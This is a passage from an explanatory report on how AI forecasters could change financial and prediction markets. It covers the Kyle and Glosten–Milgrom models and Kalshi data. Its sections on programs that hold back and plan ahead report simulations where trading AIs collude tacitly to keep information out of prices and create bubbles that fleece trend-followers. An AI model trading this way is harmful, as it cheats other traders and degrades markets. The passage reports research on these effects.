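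Breugem's calculations show that some of this confusion remains even after the traders learn from the price. Research therefore still has value without any noise traders, and the paradox disappears. The effect is small when traders are alike. Before they learn from the price, the price misses about 1% of the variation in the pooled evidence. It misses 60% in an extreme case in which the boldest traders know the least. Exactly where the market fails therefore depends partly on a convenient assumption, but the reward for research would still be slight in a market of similar traders with little noise.

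### Research that finds nothing

Grossman and Stiglitz's model assumes that a trader who pays for research always gets a real signal and knows how good it is. In *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a report for the CFA Institute, Simonian (2026) argues that cheap AI analysis will undermine this assumption by making it easy to search huge amounts of data for patterns, many of which will be coincidences. Simonian expects this to make markets more brittle rather than more efficient.

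The model suggests a partial remedy for this danger. A trader who acts on a coincidence is unknowingly a noise trader. Such mistakes make genuine research more profitable, so more traders take it up until the price is as informative as before. The remedy fails if the number of genuine researchers can't grow. If the share of informed traders stays at 5%, one of the cases in the table, doubling the standard deviation of the noise raises the unexplained variance from 0.556 to 0.81. The remedy is also less reliable if thousands of traders find the same false pattern, because in the model everyone knows how large the noise usually is.

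### How much money there is for research

In the model, trading profits pay for research, so the total profit available to informed traders limits how much research a market can support. In *The Value of Information*, Kadan and Manela (2026) estimate that total for American shares. They can't observe who is informed, so they estimate what noise traders lose, which equals the informed traders' gains if market makers break even.

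A noise trader loses money when their own buying pushes up the price. If the price rises by one cent while they buy 1,000 shares, they pay about $10 more than they would have at the old price. Informed traders try to avoid this by spreading their orders evenly over time. Kadan and Manela reason that sudden minute-to-minute swings in buying and selling therefore come from noise traders. For each minute, they multiplied the change in a share's price by the net number of shares bought, then added up the results. They did this for 8,300 companies from September 2003 to December 2024.

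The average for all informed traders together was $13,700 per company per day, or about $3.5 million a year. It was more than three times as high on days when companies announced earnings, as expected if the method measures the value of information. Across the whole market, the annual total was just 0.04% of the value of all shares.

Investors pay far more than that for the chance of beating the market. Kadan and Manela cite an estimate by the economist Kenneth French that active investing cost 0.67% of market value a year from 1980 to 2006, beyond the cost of holding the whole market. This includes fund fees and trading costs. They extended French's series and found an average of 0.50% for the period their own data covers and 0.26% for 2024, or $135 billion that year. At 0.04%, the gains from informed trading in 2024 would have been about $21 billion.

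They could not explain the gap. Fund managers provide services besides research, such as spreading investors' money over many shares, but index funds offer these much more cheaply. Market makers with enough power to keep some of the noise traders' losses would leave even less for informed traders. Informed traders might value their profits more because those profits are largest in crises, when money is scarce, but Kadan and Manela calculate that this could at most double the figure to 0.08%.

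The estimate could still be too low. The method would miss part of informed traders' gains if their orders tended to run against the price from minute to minute, for example if they bought while noise traders were pushing it down. The estimate also leaves out losses from choosing the wrong shares. An investor who buys on news that the price already reflects may lose much more than the cost of the trade. In Taiwan in the late 1990s, according to a study that Kadan and Manela cite, individual investors' poor choices of shares cost them 0.6% of market value a year. Kadan and Manela did not find a comparable total for the United States, so they leave open whether such mistakes fill the gap.

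If the 0.04% figure is roughly right, trading profits have paid for only a small part of the research behind American share prices. Fund investors have paid for most of the rest and, on average, have not got their money back. A firm whose AI captured all informed trading profits would then take about $21 billion a year from its rivals, but their fees would not stop at once, because they have long charged clients more than they could have earned for them by trading on information. Research would be in more danger if clients stopped paying, for instance because an AI adviser convinced them that index funds were better. The cost of active investing has already fallen from 0.67% of market value to 0.26%, though the total in dollars has kept rising because the market has grown.

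AI could also let the same profits support more informed traders. On a typical day, the median company's shares offered informed traders profits at a rate of about $1 million a year. At $8 each, which is what FutureSearch's system spent on its forecast of respiratory infections, a new forecast every trading day would cost about $2,000 a year. Hundreds of firms could cover that cost by trading a single company's shares, if the forecasts contained information that the price did not. But they would share the same $1 million, and the more alike their forecasts were, the sooner the price would reflect them and the less each firm would earn.

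## What a few better-informed traders do to the price

The Grossman–Stiglitz model leaves out the effect of a large trader's own orders on the price. A firm whose AI forecaster was far better than anyone else's would trade less because of that effect, so less of its forecast would reach the price.

### A single informed trader

The economist Albert Kyle worked out how much such a trader holds back in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). His model has three parties. An informed trader knows what a share will pay, noise traders place orders at random, and a market maker sees only the total of their orders. The market maker sets the price at the best estimate of the payoff given that total, which means raising it in proportion to net buying:

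price = p₀ + λ · (informed order + noise order)

Here p₀ is the price before trading starts and λ is the price impact, the amount by which each share bought moves the price. (It has nothing to do with the λ in the previous model.) If the payoff is v, an informed trader who buys x shares expects to make v − p₀ − λx on each of them. The total profit is largest when

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ

A price-taker, who ignores the effect of their own orders on the price, would keep buying until the price reached v, which would take twice as many shares.

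The market maker knows that the informed trader reasons this way, and chooses λ so that the price is right on average. If S is the variance of the payoff and σ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order, then

λ = √S / 2σ

expected profit = σ√S / 2

Suppose a share trades at £100, its payoff has a standard deviation of £10, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. Every 1,000 shares of net buying then raises the price by 50p. A trader who knows that the share will pay £110 buys 10,000 shares. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, this moves the price to £105 and the trader makes £50,000. Buying 20,000 shares would move the price to £110 and leave no profit.

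On average, the informed trader's orders are as large as the noise traders' orders. A market maker who sees net buying of 10,000 shares therefore guesses that half of it came from the informed trader. The informed trader would buy 5,000 shares if the share were worth £105, so the market maker sets the price at £105. One round of trading reveals half of what the informed trader knows, in the sense that it halves the market maker's uncertainty about the share's value, measured as variance.

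The share of the informed trader's information that the price reveals doesn't depend on the amount of noise trading. If noise trading doubles, the informed trader can double their order without being any easier to detect, so their profit doubles and the price is just as informative.

No forecaster knows the payoff exactly, but the same logic applies to the part a forecaster can predict. If one firm's forecast explains 80% of the variance in the payoff, the price explains 40% of the variance after one round of trading.

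### Several traders with the same forecast

When N firms share a forecast, each of them orders

x = (v − p₀) / ((N + 1)λ)

where v is now the payoff they expect. Each firm still holds back, but it takes no account of the profit that its buying costs the others. Together they reveal N/(N + 1) of what they know, which is two thirds for two firms and ten elevenths for ten. If S is the variance that their forecast explains, each firm's expected profit is

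σ√S / ((N + 1)√N)

Ten firms with a forecast that explains only 50% of the variance therefore get about 45% of the variance into the price, more than the single firm with the 80% forecast does. Each of the ten earns very little, one-seventeenth of what a firm would make if it had the 50% forecast to itself. Improving that firm's forecast from 50% to 80% would raise its profit by only 26%, so in this model a firm gains far more from being the only one with a forecast than from making the forecast more accurate.

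A firm that builds a better forecaster doesn't necessarily make prices less informative, because the other ten firms may still be trading. Suppose the new firm knows everything the ten know, which is 50% of the variance, and its AI alone can predict a further 30%. Eleven firms now compete over the shared 50%, so eleven twelfths of it reaches the price. Only the AI firm can trade on the other 30%, and its trading reveals half of that. The price then reflects about 61% of the variance in total.

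The table extends this calculation to cases where some ordinary firms give up. Its last column shows how much noise traders lose to informed traders, scaled so that their loss in the original market is 100.

| Firms trading | Share of variance in the price | Noise traders' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary firms | 45% | 100 |
| Ten ordinary firms and the AI firm | 61% | 166 |
| Six ordinary firms and the AI firm | 59% | 177 |
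| One ordinary firm and the AI firm | 48% | 212 |
| The AI firm alone | 40% | 220 |

The price becomes less informative than it was at the start only if all ten ordinary firms leave, which competition alone is unlikely to cause. The AI firm's arrival halves each ordinary firm's profit, mainly because the market maker, wary of the AI firm, moves the price further in response to every order. If the ordinary firms had only just been covering their costs, four of them would leave, and the remaining six would then earn enough to stay. If only one ordinary firm were left, it would earn over six times what it made before the AI existed, so it would leave only if its research had become much more expensive or its clients had left for some other reason.

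Noise traders lose more in each row than in the one above, even where the price is more accurate. Their losses have more than doubled by the row where the AI firm is alone, which gives them and the market makers who serve them a reason to stay away.

### What happens over many rounds

A firm with an exclusive forecast can also spread its orders over time. In the version of Kyle's model with continuous trading, a sole informed trader releases the information at a steady rate, and the price reflects all of it by the time the payoff becomes public. For the same total amount of noise trading, the trader earns twice as much as it would by trading all at once.

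*Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that two or more firms with identical information trade on it faster than a single firm would, because another firm will take any profit that one leaves for later. As rounds of trading become more frequent, nearly everything the firms know reaches the price almost at once.

The comparison between the single firm and the ten therefore depends on when someone trades. Suppose a company will announce its earnings in eight weeks. The ten firms put their 50% into the price almost immediately, and the share goes no higher. The single firm takes five weeks to reach 50%, but by the announcement the price contains all of its 80%. A pension fund is better off with the ten firms if it trades in the first week, and with the single firm if it trades in the last. This also assumes that nobody else obtains the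 AI's forecast in the meantime. If a second firm matched it in week three, the price would quickly absorb the rest of the 80%.

The firms in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model all have the same information, and firms compete less fiercely when their signals differ. If each of the ten firms has its own independent piece of the 50%, each is a monopolist over that piece, and one round of trading reveals only half of the total, or 25% of the variance. Foster and Viswanathan (1996) found that firms with different but related signals trade aggressively at first to profit from what their signals have in common. Once the price reflects that shared information, the firms disagree about what remains. One thinks the price is too high and another thinks it is too low, so each would rather wait for the other to push the price in a helpful direction. Back, Cao and Willard (2000) showed that trading can slow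 down so much that, after some date, the price is less informative than it would have been if a single trader had held all of the signals.

If AI led competing firms to similar forecasts, the price would reflect those forecasts sooner. But in the long run, ten firms that all know the same half of the relevant information add less to the price than ten firms that each know something different, as long as together they know more than half.

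### Evidence on large investors

Real investors differ in size and choose which companies to study. Kacperczyk, Nosal and Sundaresan (2018), in *Market Power and Price Informativeness*, added both features to a model with many assets. They had in mind the American stock market, where the ten largest investors in a company held 35% of its shares on average.

In their model, as an investor grows, its trades respond more strongly to its research, until it moves prices so much that it starts to hold back, as Kyle's trader does. If a large investor holds much of a company and misjudges it, the error also goes into the price, with few independent judgments to offset it. One benefit of growth is that large investors spread their research over more companies, because they gain less from studying any one in greater depth.

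Combining these effects, Kacperczyk and colleagues found that average price informativeness always fell as a given amount of money became concentrated in fewer hands. When large investors as a group grew at the expense of small investors who do no research, informativeness first rose and then fell. In the journal version, Kacperczyk and colleagues say size matters mainly because large investors are reluctant to trade on what they know.

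Xiong, Yang and Zheng (2024), in *Institutional Ownership Concentration and Informational Efficiency*, tested the prediction on American stocks from 1980 to 2022. They counted a price as informative if it helped predict the company's later earnings. They left out institutions that trade little and hold diversified portfolios. Among the rest, they measured concentration by the share of assets held by the five largest and by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the investors' shares and reaches 100% when one investor holds everything.

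A one-point rise in market-wide concentration went with a 25.7% fall in price informativeness, relative to its average. This figure can't hold for large changes, since a four-point rise would leave no information in prices. Even one point can be a big change, equivalent on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to going from 100 investors of equal size to 50. The estimate comes from about four decades of annual figures, in which many other things changed along with concentration.

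The comparison between individual companies is more convincing. Prices were less informative for companies whose shares were concentrated among a few active investors. To check that concentration was the cause, Xiong and colleagues looked at mergers between investment firms, which concentrate ownership in companies that both firms held but not in companies that only one held. Price informativeness and the efficiency of the companies' own investment both fell significantly more in the jointly held companies. Large shareholders also traded less, which suggests that they were deliberately limiting their trades.

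Kyle's model explains only some of this. It predicts that the price reflects two thirds of what two firms with the same forecast know, and only half if they merge, but that almost nothing is lost when ten firms become nine. The measured effects may be larger because few active investors follow any one company closely, or because merged firms also cut their research staff. Mergers are also an imperfect guide to what an AI firm would do, because they concentrate ownership without improving anyone's forecasts, whereas a firm that grew because it had a better forecaster would add new information. The study is therefore good evidence of the harm from concentration, which has to be weighed against the benefit of the better forecast.

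### Programs that learn to hold back

Ten firms reveal ten elevenths of what they know only if they compete. If they formed a cartel, they would place the same total order as a single informed trader and reveal only half of what they know. With the 50% forecast, the price would then account for 25% of the variance instead of 45%. Human traders usually have to communicate to sustain a cartel, which leaves evidence. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether trading programs could collude without communicating.

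They used a simple method called Q-learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error what pays. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each round, it changes one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit just made + ρ · best estimate for the next situation)

The number α sets how quickly new results replace old ones in the program's estimates. At the usual setting of 0.01, the latest result counts for 1% of the new estimate. The number ρ, usually 0.95, is the weight on future profits. The program mostly picks actions at random early on, then shifts to nearly always picking the action with the highest estimate.

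Two of these programs traded in a market based on Kyle's. At the start of each round, both learned what an asset would pay at the end of the round. They also remembered the previous round's price and payoff. Each then chose one of 15 order sizes, using a table of 46,500 entries. Besides noise traders and a market maker, the market had investors who bought whenever the price was below the asset's long-run average and sold whenever it was above, regardless of the news. These investors represent people who trade on price charts and funds that hedge. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate.

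The programs still ended up holding back. On a scale where 0 is the profit from competing and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel, they reached about 0.75 in a market with little noise. They earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, and even a perfect cartel of two firms would have earned only about 12.5% more. A score of 0.75 implies that the programs together moved the price about 58% of the way from its average to the true value. Competitors would have moved it 67% of the way and a cartel 50%.

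The programs did this in two ways, depending on the market. When there was little noise and many investors ignored news, the price reliably showed how much the other program had just traded. The programs learned to place small orders after the price had moved only moderately given the payoff, and large orders after it had moved a lot. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. A program that places a large order earns more in that round, but the order pushes the price past the trigger, so both programs trade heavily and earn less in the next round.

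Dou and colleagues tested this by disturbing the market after the programs had finished learning. An unexpected noise order 0.25% the size of a program's usual order did not change what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made them trade more heavily in the next round, by similar amounts. The effect was much weaker a round later and then faded. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

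The programs know nothing about each other, yet they arrive at a strategy from game theory. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the programs learn. While both are acting at random, large orders earn the most, so both begin by trading heavily. They then compete away the profit, and their estimates of what heavy trading earns fall. They learn from occasional experiments that small orders earn more after moderate prices. Once both are placing small orders, prices stay moderate, so small orders remain the best choice. They never unlearn that heavy trading is the best response to a large price move.

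This strategy can't work in noisier markets, where a program can infer too little from the price about what the other program did. It also can't work in a market close to Kyle's original, with few investors who ignore news. Informed traders in such a market have to keep their orders small relative to the noise to make any profit, so the price is always a poor record of what they did. The programs still held back in these markets because of a mistake in the way they learn.

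Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 9, but the large order's results vary much more because noise traders sometimes push the price the same way. After a run of bad luck, the program's estimate for the large order might be 6. It then switches to the small order and hardly ever tries the large one again, so the estimate stays too low. If good luck instead raised the estimate to 14, the program would keep placing large orders until their results brought the estimate back down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and the programs drift towards smaller orders. Each program loses a little by trading too cautiously but gains more because the other does the same.

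Dou and his co-authors call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Each program earned about 54 units per round in both a low-noise market and a high-noise one, where competition would have given it about 49. Collusion was weakest at intermediate noise levels. In the low-noise market, nearly all the profit came from the investors who ignored news, while noise traders broke even. In the high-noise market, those investors lost 88 units and noise traders lost 20.

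In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement when the Wharton paper says there is no agreement, communication or intent. The distinction matters for the law, but the price contains less information whether or not the trading counts as collusion.

### How robust the result is

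The collusion that comes from a learning mistake looks fragile. When both programs forgot more slowly, at an α of 0.001, their extra profit in the noisy market fell from well over half of what a cartel could gain to between a tenth and a fifth. A firm that upgrades its program while its rival doesn't can also make a lot of money at the rival's expense, so every firm has a reason to fix the mistake. Dou and colleagues reply that programs that choose their own α may settle on crude settings together, since all of them would earn less if all became sophisticated. But a trading firm's engineers choose its software, and they can calculate the best order size from Kyle's formula without trial and error.

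Better software alone wouldn't remove price-trigger collusion, because the collusion doesn't depend on a mistake. It does depend on having few firms. In the low-noise market, the programs colluded less successfully as their number rose from four to nine. They also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior stabilized. At one round per millisecond, that would take from under six hours to more than eight years of stock-market trading, and no real market reveals an asset's true value every millisecond. Firms could train their programs in simulations instead, but they would have to guess how their rivals' programs behave.

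*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026) argues that such experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because programs, unlike people, have no awareness of being in a laboratory. But even if a program behaves the same way in both settings, real markets are less stable. In the simulation, the noise, the rivals and the distribution of payoffs stay the same for millions of rounds. In a real market, a new competitor or a change in interest rates could invalidate what the programs had learned long before they finished learning.

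Slow learning can itself weaken competition among market makers. In HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), the economists Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo describe simulations of programs that compete to quote prices to investors. After about a million trades, the programs sometimes quoted prices almost twice as high as full competition would allow. They learned to charge more when the risk of adverse selection was greater, but they stopped undercutting each other too early. Learning to compete properly might have taken them billions of trades.

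Two of the results would surprise a regulator. Reducing the tick size, the smallest step by which prices can differ, sometimes widened spreads, even though it is supposed to help competition. With more prices to choose from, the programs tried each one less often and learned more slowly. The programs also raised their prices quickly when their profits were squeezed but cut them slowly when conditions improved. Adding more programs brought prices closer to the competitive level.

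High charges of this kind also keep information out of the price. If a share trades at £100 and the charge for buying it is 20p, a firm that believes the share is worth £100.10 won't buy it, so its forecast won't affect the price.

### Programs that plan ahead

The programs described so far react to the previous round. Goldstein, Dou and Ji have since studied programs that also predict how today's trades will change tomorrow's market (Knowledge at Wharton, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, 2026). Their simulated market includes trend-followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited money.

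Suppose good news raises a share's true value from £100 to £110. Informed programs that plan ahead all buy heavily and push the price to £120. The rise attracts trend-followers, and the programs sell to them. The price then falls back to £110, and the trend-followers lose money. Goldstein calls such a fall a "crash-like reversal". The same can happen in reverse after bad news.

This is harder to keep up than simply holding back, for two reasons given in Dou (2026), *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Once the price is far above the true value, each program would do better by selling before the others. And if one program spoils the plan early, so no bubble forms, the others have little way to punish it. When trend-following was strong, the programs still found a workable strategy that used a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating.

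Programs that exploit trend-followers would damage price discovery by making the price move too far in response to news and then reverse, whereas programs that hold back make it move too little. Someone who looked at the price partway through would be misled about how good the news was. The scheme depends on trend-followers continuing to lose money without learning, and on arbitrageurs having too little capital to stop it. A firm with a good forecaster and a lot of capital could profit by selling at £120, so adding informed firms that don't take part should make the bubbles smaller.

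### Whether language models would do the same

Most AI forecasters are built on language models rather than Q-learning, which fills in a table by trial and error. *Ex Machina*, a working paper, makes the most direct comparison by putting both kinds of AI into the same game. The players had money in a mutual fund and decided whether to withdraw it early. Withdrawing makes more sense when more of the others do it, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them. The Q-learning programs acted together but withdrew early too often. The language models stayed closer to what economic theory recommends, but they coordinated less well because they had different beliefs about what the others would do. In an interview about the paper, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes the trade-off as more stability but less predictability.

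That is mildly reassuring about collusion that comes from a learning mistake. A language model can work out the best order from a description of the market, and a run of bad luck won't necessarily make it avoid large orders permanently. But a game about withdrawals doesn't test trading on private information, and language models stood out in that game for failing to coordinate. If several firms used the same model, their beliefs might differ less.

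Language models could also make price-trigger collusion easier. The Q-learning programs took at least 20 million rounds to find a strategy that textbooks on industrial economics explain in a few pages. A language model was probably trained on several such textbooks. It could detect that a rival was trading less aggressively and do the same within a few rounds, which would remove the main practical objection to the simulations. It is unknown whether a language model would do this in a market with real noise and changing competitors, because Dou et al. ran their experiments with Q-learning.

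A more capable informed trader could also cause problems without colluding. Kyle's market maker can infer information from the order flow only because he or she knows how the informed trader turns a forecast into an order. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents, which would make prices harder to interpret.

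The market maker in Dou's simulations shows one way around this. It uses records of the last 10,000 rounds to estimate how order flow relates to the asset's value, without any information about how the programs choose their trades. This works well as long as the programs keep trading in the same way. An AI that changed its strategy whenever the market maker had learned to interpret its trades would keep more of its information out of the price, and for longer, than Kyle's trader could.

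## Why other traders might leave the market

Noise traders in Kyle's model keep placing orders however much they lose, but real traders and market makers can stop. Both lose money when they trade with someone who knows more, a problem called adverse selection, and a superhuman forecaster would increase those losses.

### How a better forecaster widens the spread

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that adverse selection alone can produce a bid-ask spread, even if market makers have no costs and competition holds their profits to zero. In the model, traders arrive one at a time, and each can buy one unit, sell one or leave. Because any trader may be informed, the market maker sets the ask price at the asset's expected value given that someone wants to buy, and the bid price at its expected value given that someone wants to sell.

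Suppose a contract will pay 0 or 100p with equal odds. A share μ of traders are informed, with a forecast that is right with probability q, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the contract is going to pay 100p, the next trader will buy with probability μq + (1 − μ)/2. Since the two payoffs are equally likely, and so are purchases and sales, this is also the chance that the contract will pay 100p given that somebody has just bought it. The prices are therefore

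price to buy = 50 + 50μ(2q − 1)

price to sell = 50 − 50μ(2q − 1)

spread = 100μ(2q − 1)

With μ at 0.2, raising q from 0.60 to 0.95 widens the spread from 4p to 18p. An ordinary buyer then pays 59p, instead of 52p, for a contract worth 50p on average. Of every 100 buyers, 80 are ordinary traders who lose 9p each, or 720p in total. The other 20 pay 59p for contracts worth 95p on average, so they gain 36p each, also 720p in total, and the market maker breaks even.

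The spread narrows as the market maker learns from the orders. If all the informed traders have the same 95% forecast, the price will be about 85p once purchases outnumber sales by five, and the spread will be less than 8p. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, doubling the share of informed traders from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread at first, but the price reflects nearly everything they know after only a quarter as many trades. People who can wait therefore lose less. But waiting works only if others keep trading, and an AI that made a new forecast every hour could keep renewing its advantage.

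### When the market closes

When ordinary traders leave, they make the problem worse for those who stay. Suppose a market has 20 informed traders with the 95% forecast and 80 ordinary traders who differ in how much they need to trade. Those who need to most would accept a loss of 20p per contract, those who need to least would accept none, and the rest are spread evenly between them. A spread of 18p costs 9p per trade, so 36 of the 80 leave. Informed traders are now 31% of the market and the spread has to rise to 28p, which drives out 20 more. The informed share then reaches 46% and the spread 41p, which costs about 20.5p per trade, more than any of the remaining ordinary traders will accept. Once only informed traders are left, the market maker has to charge them 95p for contracts they value at 95p, and trade stops.

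With a 60% forecast, the same market settles at a spread of 4.4p and keeps 71 of its ordinary traders. With an 80% forecast, it settles at 20p and keeps 40. With an 82% forecast, the market maker cannot break even at any spread, so a small improvement in the forecast can close a market that still had 40 ordinary traders.

The result depends heavily on how badly people need to trade. If the keenest of them would accept a loss of 30p, the market would stay open even with the 95% forecast, with 40 ordinary traders and a spread of 30p. Glosten and Milgrom show that the market never closes if ordinary traders will trade at any price. But once a market closes, informed traders can't reveal what they know by trading, so it stays closed until they leave or their information becomes public some other way.

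Competition among market makers can make a breakdown more likely. In Glosten (1989), *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist*, competing market makers expect to break even on every trade, while a monopolist can accept losses on some trades and recover them on others. The monopolist therefore keeps the market more liquid when there is a lot of informed trading. But a monopolist can also overcharge when there are few informed traders.

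Bhattacharya and Spiegel (1991), in *Insiders, Outsiders, and Market Breakdowns*, found that outsiders refuse to trade when an insider's desire to profit from information outweighs the desire to reduce risk. For example, a founder who sells shares may have bad news about her company, or may just want less of her wealth in it. A firm that trades only on its AI's forecasts is not trading to reduce risk, so others would avoid trading with it if they could recognise its orders.

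Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a more general result, often called the no-trade theorem. Suppose traders have already made every exchange that benefits both sides, such as sharing risks, and then each learns something private. If they are all rational, and all know it, they will never agree to another trade. Ann's offer of 55p for Ben's contract is evidence to Ben that it is worth more, and his willingness to sell at that price is evidence to Ann that it is worth less. They can't both profit from the same bet, so at least one of them should refuse. Trade therefore requires another motive, such as a need for cash, or a mistake by one of the traders.

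### Who pays for informed trading on Kalshi

Prediction markets seem especially likely to break down, because hardly anybody uses them to raise cash and each contract pays everything or nothing. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) looks for signs of trouble in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. It compares single-name markets, which are about one company or person, with broad-based markets on matters such as inflation or share indices. Insiders are more likely to have an advantage in single-name markets, because a few people may know whether a chief executive is about to resign, while nobody knows where a share index will close tomorrow.

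Net buying of a given size moved prices more in single-name markets, and almost none of the movement reversed, as expected if the buyers were informed. But spreads were only modestly wider. Using quotes no more than five minutes old, Bartlett and O'Hara found that trading cost about 0.7 cents more per contract in the average single-name market.

Spreads this narrow can't cover much informed trading. The typical cost of trading, half the spread, was about 3 cents per contract. For a contract priced at 50 cents, that would cover the market maker's losses only if at most 6% of traders knew the outcome. If 20% knew it, the market maker would need 10 cents, which matches Glosten and Milgrom's formula. Market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based markets, although they might be expected to avoid single-name markets. These figures exclude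 fees and assume that market makers hold each contract until it pays out, as most appear to do on Polymarket.

The extra money came from people who overpaid for "yes". In the typical single-name market, the price of "yes" was 4.5 percentage points too high, compared with 0.2 points in broad-based markets. Single-name contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time.

In one market, traders bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bought "no". Market makers still made $29,274 because enough other people had bought "yes".

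Market makers lost $85,407 on a market about whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" while discussing its results. An executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of "yes" jumped. But the rules required the exact words, and traders who noticed this bought "no" for the next 40 minutes. They could win that money without inside information, by reading the rules carefully and listening to a public broadcast, a task well suited to an AI.

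The losses of "yes" buyers can offset only a limited increase in what market makers lose to better forecasters. Across all the settled single-name markets, market makers won about $24.9 million from traders who bet wrongly and lost about $20.3 million to traders who bet correctly. If those losses had been 23% higher and nothing else had changed, market makers would have earned nothing. Some of the winning traders were lucky rather than informed, so informed traders' winnings would have to rise by more than 23% to have this effect. Market makers could also widen their spreads. But the data end in March 2026, a few months before the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems that it couldn't distinguish from superforecasters.

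So far, growth has brought in more people who overpay. The bias in single-name markets was small until late 2024 and then grew as Kalshi's monthly volume climbed to $4.1 billion. Bartlett and O'Hara explain why other traders don't correct the bias by selling "yes" in every market. That strategy would have earned more than twice the market makers' total profit, but its results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market. Its worst losses would all have come in markets where the answer was "yes", because it sold to informed buyers without also buying from people who wrongly bet on "no".

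These figures are good evidence that noise traders don't simply leave when they lose. However, Kalshi's data don't identify accounts across markets, so they can't show whether the same people keep losing or new people replace them. Citadel Securities and other large professional market makers in shares had not joined Kalshi during the period studied, partly because they could not hedge the contracts they would have to hold.

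AI could also reduce the subsidy by giving ordinary bettors better advice. If a chatbot told people that "yes" was too expensive and they listened, prices would become less biased but market makers would lose their main source of income.

Stock markets have a different kind of noise trader, such as a family selling investments to buy a house. The family will probably accept a somewhat wider spread, but it may be able to sell an index fund instead of shares in one company. Knowing a lot about one company gives an AI much less of an advantage in trading an index fund. Ordinary traders are therefore more likely to stop trading individual shares than to stop investing, and a small company's shares could lose their liquidity while the stock market as a whole stayed liquid.

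### A minority that changes from question to question

Most people in today's prediction markets sometimes lose. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022) studied Almanis, a forecasting site that paid out about £70,000 in prizes between 2015 and 2017, in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*. They looked for people who traded as if they had their own estimate of the odds, buying when the price fell below where they had last stopped trading and selling when it rose above that level.

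On average, 7.3% of a market's traders behaved this way. Their trades made prices more accurate, while the other traders' combined trades looked like noise. Markets with at least two of these traders forecast better than markets with fewer. In the published version, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) report that these traders, unlike the others, earned more than the minimum that theory predicts for an informed trader. The method can miss informed traders in markets where the price is right from the start, because they have little reason to trade.

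Different people were informed about different questions. The person who met the test most often did so in 64 markets but failed it in 42 others. Someone who lost money on one question could therefore win it back on another. An AI forecaster that beat people on nearly every question would take that chance away.

Polymarket may already be closer to this situation, since Gomez-Cram found that about 3% of its accounts earned persistent profits. The Jerusalem Post reports that these traders tend to be the first to react to new information. Polymarket has grown anyway, so people will evidently bet against a minority who consistently win, at least while they can't tell who is on the other side of a trade.

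### Giving the market maker an AI

Adverse selection disappears if the market maker knows as much as the informed traders. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the spread is then zero. In the earlier example, a market maker with the same 95% forecast could quote 95p or 5p to everyone, and ordinary traders would get a fair price.

This works only against traders with better analysis, not against those with private information. An AI that compared Netflix's words with Kalshi's rules could have saved the market makers most of their $85,407, but it couldn't have known what Bezos's stepson had told his friends. Market makers can get some warning of private information from the orders they receive. Bartlett and O'Hara found that one-sided trading in single-name markets predicted losses for market makers, who could respond by widening their spreads or withdrawing. Either response protects them but leaves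 other traders with a worse price or no price at all.

A market maker with the second-best AI will still lose to the best one. *Calibrated Agents as Market Makers* calculates that an AI makes money as a market maker only if the spread is larger than a certain multiple of its average forecasting error. A less accurate AI can therefore still be useful in obscure markets with wide spreads and no human market makers.

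The same paper tested five language models on 15 Polymarket questions. Their forecasts were within 0.029 of the market price on average, but their error against the actual outcomes was as high as 0.437. Some of that error may be chance, since even a perfect forecast of 60% is off by 0.4 when the event happens. Still, an AI that mostly repeats the market price can't help a market maker find out whether that price is wrong.

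If all market makers have the same AI and compete until the spread is zero, none of them can recover what they paid for it, which is the Grossman–Stiglitz problem again. If only one has the AI, it can avoid losses to informed traders, but the others will still lose money to them and may leave. The remaining market maker could then raise its charges until ordinary traders were no better off than before.

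### Paying a sponsor's money instead

A sponsor who wants to know the answer to a question can cover the losses instead, as the experimenter did for Ann, Ben and Cara. The program that sold them contracts used the logarithmic market scoring rule, invented by the economist Robin Hanson:

price of "yes" = e^(y/B) / (e^(y/B) + e^(n/B))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold so far, and B sets how slowly the price moves. Almanis used the same rule. Galanis points out that such a market always offers a trade and doesn't need noise traders. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that this kind of market produced more accurate forecasts than one in which traders quoted prices to one another, especially on questions that attracted little trading.

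If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most B × ln 2, or about 0.69B. If B is $1,000, that limit is $693. A trader who knows that the true chance is 90% will buy about 2,200 contracts for $1,609, which moves the price to 90%. The trader makes $588 if the event happens and loses the $1,609 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of $368.

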